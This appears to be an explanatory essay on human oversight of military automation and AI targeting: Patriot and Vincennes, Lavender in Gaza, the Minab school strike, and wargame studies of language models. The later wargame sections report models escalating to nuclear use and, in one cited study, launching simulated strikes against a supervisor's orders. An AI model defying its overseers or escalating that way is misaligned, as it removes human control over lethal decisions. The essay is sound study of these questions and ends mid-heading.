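In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. But in the main phase of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare false alarm was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

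### What a crew would have needed to know

The cases differ in whether the machine was right and in what people did about it:

| Situation | What the machine indicated | Was it right? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft | Yes | Believed it was diving |
| Kunduz, gunship off its orbit | An open field | No | Chose the hospital instead |
| Kunduz, back in orbit | The intended building | Yes | Stayed with the hospital |
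| Patriot and the Tornado | An enemy missile | No | Accepted it and fired |

None of these crews could see the last two columns while making the decision. They had to judge how much each clue was worth. The odds calculation for radiologists works here too, with L now comparing a hostile target with a harmless one. With several clues,

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

A clue with an L near 1 should barely change the odds, however alarming it feels. On the Vincennes, the radio silence was such a clue, because a busy airline pilot might not answer either. The schedule gave better starting odds than the crew seem to have used, since ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day and F-14s had been flying only about one patrol a day from there. But the crew had reasons to raise the odds of a fighter, because the airliner was 27 minutes late and Iranian fighters had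 taken off during a battle with American ships in April.

The formula also requires the clues to be independent. Suppose a reported descent is four times as likely if the aircraft is attacking than if it is not. If four people each read the descent from the data, their reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 4⁴, or 256. If three of them are repeating the fourth, the odds should rise only by a factor of four. On the Vincennes, three others supported the coordinator's claim of a descent, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

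In Kunduz, the controller's confirmations were almost useless because he could not see what the crew were looking at. He would probably have said yes whether or not they had found the right building. Asking him three times made the crew more confident without giving them new information. It would have been more useful to ask whether the building in their sights was at the coordinates he had sent. Once the gunship was back in its orbit, they would have found that it was not.

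The gunship's crew also needed to remember why they had stopped trusting the coordinates. If someone had written down "sensors unreliable while we are off our orbit", the return to orbit would have been the obvious time to re-enter the coordinates and restart the search. On the Vincennes, someone needed to read the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, without relying on what anyone else had said. The Patriot crew needed another source, such as a working link to headquarters, because checking the same screen more carefully could not have solved their problem.

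These checks take time, and the gunship crew at Kunduz had more of it than the crew of the Vincennes. If Flight 655 had been an attacking fighter, waiting another minute could have led to American deaths. The gunship had circled for more than an hour, and its crew could see no fighting at the building they were about to destroy.

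## Commanders' loosened limits and bypassed warnings in Gaza and Minab

The crews of the Vincennes and the Kunduz gunship each attacked one wrong target. Commanders can do more damage because their rules on how many civilians a strike may kill, or how carefully staff must check a target, apply to thousands of strikes. After October 7, 2023, Israeli commanders loosened such rules in Gaza while their staff used AI to find targets much faster than before. In February 2026, American commanders approved a set of targets in Iran that included a school. According to CNN's sources, they had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on Iran was out of date.

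As far as anyone has reported, no machine recommended that either group of commanders spare a particular person or building. The Israeli commanders loosened the limits on their tools and staff, and the American commanders bypassed warnings that another check was needed.

### How Lavender and the Gospel produce targets

The first detailed account of Lavender came from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. They described a machine-learning system that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and looks for people with similar patterns. The Gospel, an older system, recommends buildings instead of people. A third system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military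 when a man marked as a target entered his home.

As with a court's risk score, someone has to set the score above which Lavender marks a person, and a lower threshold marks more people on weaker evidence. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, but that the total kept changing with the definition of a militant. One officer said they had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

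The Gospel mainly let Israel find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

### Twenty seconds for each name

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and concluded that about 90% of the people had links to an armed group. The army then let officers adopt the lists without studying the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and felt that a human reviewer added only a stamp of approval.

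Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The shorter check saved time but could catch very few mistakes. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of these people would also be men, so confirming the target's sex would not have revealed the error. From the 90% result, officers could estimate roughly how many names were wrong, but not which ones.

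This looks like automation bias, but the officers were also following a policy. Their superiors had accepted a 10% error rate and decided that a closer look was unnecessary. Training the officers to be more sceptical would have achieved little while they had dozens of names to approve each day.

### Who set the limit on civilian deaths

The New York Times reported in December 2024 on how Israel's limits had changed, using dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on October 7, hours after Hamas began its attack on Israel, the military's leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike ordinary fighters as well as commanders. The order also raised the number of civilians they could put at risk:

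| Period | Civilians an officer could put at risk in one strike |
|---|---|
| Earlier conflicts in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| From October 7, 2023 | Up to 20 |
| From November 2023 | About half as many, for low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat |

A second order, on October 8, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described the limit as a precaution, but an expert on the law of war told the newspaper that officers might have read it as a quota. The military removed it two days later.

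Abraham's sources gave similar figures. They said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant whom Lavender had marked, though in the past it had accepted none for someone of that rank. For a few senior commanders, it approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

Even these limits applied only to an estimate. To save time, staff often calculated how many people were in a house instead of watching it:

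estimated occupants = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood still there

The army counted a house with ten residents as holding five people if it thought half the neighbourhood had fled. If the family had stayed and taken in ten relatives, the house would actually hold 20. An officer could then keep to the limit on paper and still kill many more people than it allowed.

### Separating machine error from human policy

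A simple calculation shows how much of the harm could come from Lavender's mistakes and how much from the commanders' limits. Let S be the number of strikes, e the share aimed at someone who is not a militant, and c the average number of bystanders killed in each. If every strike kills its target, the number of civilian deaths is

D = S × (e + c)

If 100 strikes had Lavender's reported error rate of 10% and killed an average of three bystanders each, a number chosen purely for illustration, they would kill 310 civilians, including the ten people targeted by mistake. A perfect machine would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and reduce civilian deaths to 270. Keeping the imperfect machine but reducing the average to one bystander per strike would reduce them to 110. In this example, the commanders' tolerance for bystander deaths affects the death toll much more than the machine's accuracy does.

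The technology still mattered because it raised the number of strikes, S. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike allows far more deaths when an army can find 100 targets a day than when it can find 50 a year. The looser limit and the larger number of strikes multiplied each other's effects, and commanders chose both, since they decided how many of the new targets to attack.

The Israeli military rejected much of Abraham's account. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, not a list of approved targets. It also said that analysts must examine every target independently, and that officers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage each time.

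The denial that any such predictive tool exists is hard to accept. The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which a colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 war. He added that people made the final decisions. His talk does not show how carefully anyone checked the names two years after that war, and the evidence on this is still mainly the testimony of anonymous officers.

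The change in the limits is better established, because reporters saw military records and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7. The military said the new rules were lawful, and Israel blames Hamas for placing its fighters among civilians. That argument could justify accepting more deaths per strike than before, but it is about what people should tolerate, so making Lavender more accurate could not settle it.

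### How a school stayed on the American target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. Later changes made its new use clearer: three public entrances opened onto the street, the nearby watchtowers disappeared, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

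The American target database still listed the building as a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database, and one agency is responsible for keeping each site's entry current. One of the Post's sources thought the agency responsible for this entry was either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval facility seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no connection to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Other staff later reviewed the site several times without correcting the database entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating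 the school as a legitimate target.

The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on staff entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A government watchdog pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020, six years before the strike.

### The warnings and the strike

The military's software warned that much of its intelligence on Iran was old. Three people told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the information behind the target list was years out of date and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' account of CNN's July 2026 report. The alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop its targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

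Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN follow-up, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and believed the decision directly contributed to the attack on the school.

The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence. Nobody has reported that any warning identified the building as a school, so the commanders may not have known that it was one. But if CNN's sources are right, they knew that nobody had recently checked what some of the buildings were.

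Officers at Central Command then used the outdated DIA data to create the strike coordinates. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. When staff at the school learned of it that morning, they started calling parents to collect their children. Many parents had less than half an hour. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, collected witness accounts and local reports of the strike. According to most of them, two missiles hit the school soon after 11 a.m. Some mention a third.

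The military's preliminary investigation found that the United States had fired on the school, though President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, hitting a building nearby.

The death counts differ:

| Who gave the count | Total killed | Children killed |
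|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175 | Most of the total |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 182 | 168 |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, in October | At least 157 | 123 |

The two lower totals are the best supported. The prosecutor revised an earlier count of 168 dead after detailed investigations, and Airwars identified all 157 people in its minimum by name. The earlier 168 included everyone killed, so the report of 168 dead children may have started as a misreading of that count. The prosecutor's count also includes a six-month-old fetus.

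### March: officials blame human error

Investigators considered whether an AI model or data-processing program had caused the mistake. Within two weeks of the strike, officials told the Times that this was unlikely and that a common kind of human error was more probable. Central Command should have verified the DIA's information, but staff sometimes skip that step in the opening days of a war.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing likewise blamed the analysts who had spent years building the target lists and had missed, or failed to record, public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters reporters found the school in Iranian business listings.

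The 2019 note makes this explanation look less complete than it did in March. At least one analyst had recognised that the building looked like a school, so the failure also lay in how that observation was handled afterwards. Ordinary software could have helped by copying the note into the target database or attaching it to the entry as a warning.

It is also unclear how the target was reviewed just before the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that people normally review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare recent satellite images with older ones. A separate, optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.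 Nobody has publicly established whether Central Command skipped it.

### July: CNN's sources blame commanders

CNN's account moves some of the responsibility up the chain of command. Unlike an analyst who overlooks a playground by mistake, a commander who approves a target after reading that the intelligence is years old knowingly accepts a risk, even without knowing which building is the dangerous one.

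How serious that risk was depends on figures that the military has not released. If n targets carried a warning and a share p of them had become civilian sites, the expected number of civilian sites struck would be

n × p

With 300 old entries and p at only 1%, the commanders should have expected to hit three civilian sites. If the chance is independent for each entry, the probability of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Approving the whole list therefore makes a disaster likely, even when p is so small that ignoring any single warning can seem reasonable.

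The commanders were under pressure. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Two people told the Post that this pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back, so a commander could reasonably fear that delay would lead to American deaths.

That reasoning is much weaker for a fixed building, like the target in Minab, than for an aircraft flying towards a ship. Staff could have checked the building before the war began. In a letter demanding the investigation's findings, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack. Commanders could also have struck only recently checked targets on the first day and postponed the rest. The delay would probably have mattered little for most buildings, though it might have mattered for weapons that Iran could have used or moved overnight.

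Even if the commanders had ordered another review, it might not have saved the school. Reviewers had left the entry unchanged several times since 2019. A new review would have helped only if someone had looked at recent images or searched for the building elsewhere, instead of confirming that the old entry was still in the database. By bypassing the warnings, the commanders lost a real chance to prevent the strike, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

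### September: staff cuts and trust in Maven

The third explanation comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises the investigation's findings. The headline overstates AI's role, because the findings the article describes also include outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

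The Pentagon had cut its staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command fell from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The program these people had worked on began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say it would almost certainly have reduced deaths if the administration had not ended it in 2025. That seems plausible for Minab, where someone comparing a map of local schools with the target list might have noticed the overlap. But the cuts cannot explain why the target list entry was wrong, because it had been out of date since about 2016 and remained so while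 the program existed.

Bloomberg's sources also described overreliance on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports in one program, so officers can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents.

Accounts of Maven's role in choosing targets conflict. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder attributes about 1,000 suggestions on the first day to Claude, whereas the Times says that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The difference may not matter much for the school, because Maven may simply have passed on an old mistake faster. The United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran, and a former senior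 defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one.

According to Erfan's summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. This suggests that the check some staff expected was technically possible and that Maven had lacked it or had a weaker version, though it does not prove that the earlier version was faulty.

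Older figures on Maven's accuracy have little relevance to this failure. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Those tests measured how well each recognised objects in images. The problem in Minab was an outdated label in the database, which had the building's location right.

### How two checks can become none

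Misplaced trust in a machine can be worse than having no machine. Suppose that human reviewers miss 20% of outdated entries and that software independently misses 30%. If both do their part, an outdated entry gets past them only 6% of the time:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

If the reviewers stop checking because they expect the software to do it, the rate rises to 30%. If the software was also never designed to look for outdated entries, all of them get through. Each group can then believe that someone else is checking when nobody is.

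This can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The Times recounts that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the agency's staff were spread too thin.

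The July and September accounts of Minab are hard to reconcile. If the military's targeting platform was already warning that the intelligence was old, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag the same problem. The warnings may have appeared in a different program from Maven and reached senior commanders but not the people preparing the strikes. Or they may have covered much of the list, and staff expected Maven to pick out the few entries that mattered. One of the accounts may also be wrong, since both depend on anonymous sources who may want to protect themselves or their colleagues.

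Even the explanation that blames AI involves decisions by people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. If that was true in Minab, a person approved the strike on the school, probably with too little time or information for the approval to protect anyone. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

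### The unreleased investigation

Within a week, military analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. The DIA normally carries out the third stage, a thorough review of all the intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July and that skipping it was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An American official replied that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

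The general leading that inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official told CNN that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. Meanwhile, according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Commanders still bombing Iran could have used that information to avoid a similar mistake.

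In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Minab school report would not be released until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The report had been almost finished for months.

Who was most at fault depends on details that are still missing. If the warning on the Minab entry was one of thousands that appeared on almost every target, much of the blame belongs to whoever let the database go out of date and designed an alert that nobody could act on in time. If it was one of a few dozen, the commanders who bypassed it had far less excuse. Staff who trusted Maven deserve more blame if their training had told them what it could not check, and less if someone had assured them that it would catch old data. Press reports so far point to both a bypassed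 check and misplaced trust in a machine, but they don't show which contributed more to the strike on the school.

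## Whether people or AI models are more aggressive in military experiments

People who call an override harmful usually assume that the machine would have been more restrained. The attacks described so far can't test that assumption, because nobody has reported a machine advising anyone to hold fire. Experiments come closer to testing it, but most compare people with machines instead of letting one overrule the other.

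### Ronald Arkin's case for robots that hold fire

Around 2010 the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure whether someone is an enemy, while a soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal. It also has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment. Arkin expected robots to have better sensors and to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators blamed for the Vincennes shooting. He also thought robots working alongside soldiers might deter crimes by reporting them.

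Arkin did not expect robots to be perfect, only better than soldiers, so his argument depends on how soldiers behave. His main evidence is a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with treating noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
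| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants.

The link with anger fits Arkin's argument, although heavy combat could cause both the anger and the abuse. These findings mostly concern attitudes and lesser mistreatment, and do not show how often soldiers shoot people unlawfully. Arkin also cites evidence that many soldiers hold back from firing. In one set of interviews from the Second World War, 80% of the men had had the chance to fire at enemy positions, but only 15% had done so. Historians have disputed the 15% figure. Another study found that half of the F-86 fighter pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. Arkin presents these findings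 as evidence that it is hard to train people to fight, but they also suggest that people may show more restraint than the law requires.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's team designed software called an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between a robot's control system and its weapons, and applies a rule that can be simplified to:

may fire = target identified AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies

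The robot's prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, and its obligations come from its mission orders. If the robot may fire, the software starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders. If the expected harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the software considers weaker weapons. If none is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

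Under the design in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), one operator could stop a shot immediately, but forcing a shot that the governor had blocked would take two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior. The operator would first have to read and tick off an explanation of each rule the shot might break. The system would then report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The researchers thought it might be wiser to leave out the power to force a shot, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

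This design makes lenient overrides easy and harsher ones difficult, the reverse of the approval rule at Allegheny County's hotline.

The team tested a program that explains the governor's rules to operators. The scenario was based on a real gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery, which the American military had decided not to bomb. The program correctly showed that the mission called for an attack but that the laws of war protected the site. The test did not show that a robot could recognise a cemetery or a fighter, though the governor's design assumes that it can identify targets accurately. If the robot had relied on the outdated American database in Minab, it would not have identified the school as a protected site.

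### Whether a lawful machine would show mercy

Military ethicists still disagree about whether battlefield AI would lead to more ethical choices. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, optimists expect fewer civilian deaths, while pessimists fear that soldiers will show less moral restraint.

One objection to Arkin is the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that someone must answer for a war crime, and that it would be unfair to blame a commander for what an autonomous robot did. Arkin and colleagues reply that operators can accept responsibility before a mission by reviewing and approving each rule that would make the robot fire. But they kept machine learning out of almost all the ethical software so that people could inspect its rules. The language models that armed forces now use have no such list of rules to approve, so the reply is much less convincing for them.

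In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines might follow the law better than people. They object that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but do not oblige them to. A soldier may spare a lawful target out of pity, or because the killing seems pointless. They argue that an autonomous weapon would systematically use all the force the law allows.

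Arkin's governor partly avoids this problem because it requires an obligation to fire as well as legal permission. But the robot's restraint then depends on whoever writes the obligations. If a commander writes broad ones, as Israeli commanders did when they loosened their limits in Gaza, the robot will carry them out every time.

Suppose that soldiers face N lawful targets and spare a share m of them, that each lawful attack kills an average of b bystanders, and that the soldiers also kill U civilians unlawfully. A machine that attacks every lawful target and makes no mistakes would kill fewer civilians only if

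U > N × m × b

Suppose there are 200 lawful targets, soldiers spare 10% of them, and each attack kills one bystander on average. The machine then does better only if the soldiers' unlawful attacks kill more than 20 people. This calculation leaves out anyone the spared fighters later kill. It also shows that Arkin and his critics are partly arguing about how often soldiers break the law and how often they show mercy, both of which someone could try to measure.

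A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay extends the argument about restraint to software that only recommends targets, because such software can produce so many so quickly. The essay describes this as theoretical analysis, not an empirical finding.

### Experts and older models in a Taiwan crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to national security experts and language models. The October 2024 version covers 107 experts, and a fuller version covers 214 experts in 48 teams. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

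The game was set in 2026, with an American aircraft carrier group facing many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Players advised the US president. In the first move, they planned a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and killed Chinese crew members. They then had to respond to China, which wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. For the comparison, a single model simulated a team of six people and their discussion.

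The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more restrained in others. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were not more like the experts.

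After beginning with de-escalation, the models may also have been more likely than the expert teams to act aggressively in the second move. The rate was 65% for the experts, 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The experts' rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance.

The president had given the players three priorities, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the models' instructions, GPT-3.5 more often recommended firing at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often recommended holding fire. This is a problem for Arkin's argument, because an instruction to protect soldiers can push a machine towards shooting first, even though it may have no interest in its own survival.

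The researchers had told the models to imitate human teams accurately, so some of the differences may reflect how poorly the models imitate experts rather than what they would advise if asked directly. The imitation was crude, since describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated players rarely disagreed.

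### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) writes that the Lamparth study found models significantly more aggressive than people, which overstates that study's mixed results. In his own experiment, newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

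| Share of its games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more violent one. This led GPT-5.2 to all-out war twice, though it had already chosen extreme nuclear options both times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

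GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, testing the model only without deadlines could have made it look much safer than it was.

These games are evidence against two of Arkin's expectations. The models' stated reasons for escalating resembled those of frightened or proud leaders. In one game, Claude's explanation for a major nuclear attack was that rivals everywhere would notice if it backed down. The models also made errors that look like scenario fulfilment. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but predicted only a threat, and then lost to a nuclear attack. However, Arkin had in mind robots that follow explicit rules, not language models trained on human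 writing.

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models show how models behave, not how people make decisions in a crisis. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less writing explains how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early, so the models had fewer examples of restraint to learn from.

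This is a good reason not to use Payne's games to predict what a president would do. It matters less for predicting what an AI adviser might recommend, because that depends on the model's own behaviour. But Payne's models played leaders rather than advisers, and their instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. No people played the same game, so the high rates of nuclear use cannot show that people would have been more restrained.

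Studies of other models have also found escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested showed some initial escalation, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In those cases the supervisor was more restrained than the model, and a person able to block the model's action would have prevented harm.

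### How cadets and civilians responded to advice

Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment with West Point cadets and young civilians tested how people respond to advice, not how aggressive the machine is. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser, an AI or a human, as either extensively tested or still in testing.

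The 236 cadets took part in May 2025. The 702 civilians, all aged 25 or under, came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. Civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4%.

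Civilians had more reason than cadets to accept advice, because they had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while cadets had identified 77%. After adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers still estimated that civilians followed the AI's wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference. Other possible explanations are the kind of people who attend West Point and the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

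The rate of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is much less reliable. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so that rate would mean cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Since the cadets were good at the task, many had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The main results also combine two different mistakes, calling a friendly aircraft hostile and calling a hostile one friendly, so they do not show whether cadets or civilians were more willing to shoot.

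### When people could reject advice about killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of that question. In two experiments, participants identified people as enemy fighters or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could keep or reverse their decision. Before starting, they saw pictures of innocent civilians and of the destruction after a drone strike, and the researchers urged them to treat the task as real.

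The robot disagreed at random, but participants still reversed both identifications and decisions to kill. According to UC Merced's *Study*, their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. If they were equally likely to abandon right and wrong answers, they must have reversed about half of them:

0.70 − 0.70x + 0.30x = 0.50, so x = 0.50

The experiment therefore shows people giving in to bad advice much more clearly than it shows them overriding good advice. The fall in accuracy does not show whether the reversals led to more or less killing.

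*Robots in the moral loop* describes a longer study, in which 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians', and received advice to take the utilitarian option, meant to produce the best overall result. Cadets with the robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Some of these cadets still agreed with its recommendation because they also thought that fewer deaths were better.

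To find out whether people use overrides to be more violent, an experiment would need to vary whether the AI advises striking or holding fire, and then compare how often people reject each kind of advice:

aggression gap = (share of advice to hold fire rejected) − (share of advice to strike rejected)

This resembles the measure that Koulish and Calvo used for immigration officers. A positive gap would mean that people more often overrode the AI to strike. The AI's advice would also have to be better than the participants' own judgment, as a good military tool's might be. Holbrook's participants would have done better to ignore the robot completely, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when people overrule a machine that is usually right.

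## Laws that require human oversight and the reasons for keeping it

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that a person who can overrule a machine will do it well. Governments still favour human oversight. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and China said after talks with the United States that the two countries should keep it "always under human control". Existing rules differ in what they require. A rule can require that a person take part in each decision, that a person be able to intervene, or that someone show that the interventions help. The main European and American rules do not require anyone to show that the interventions help.

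### What three rules require

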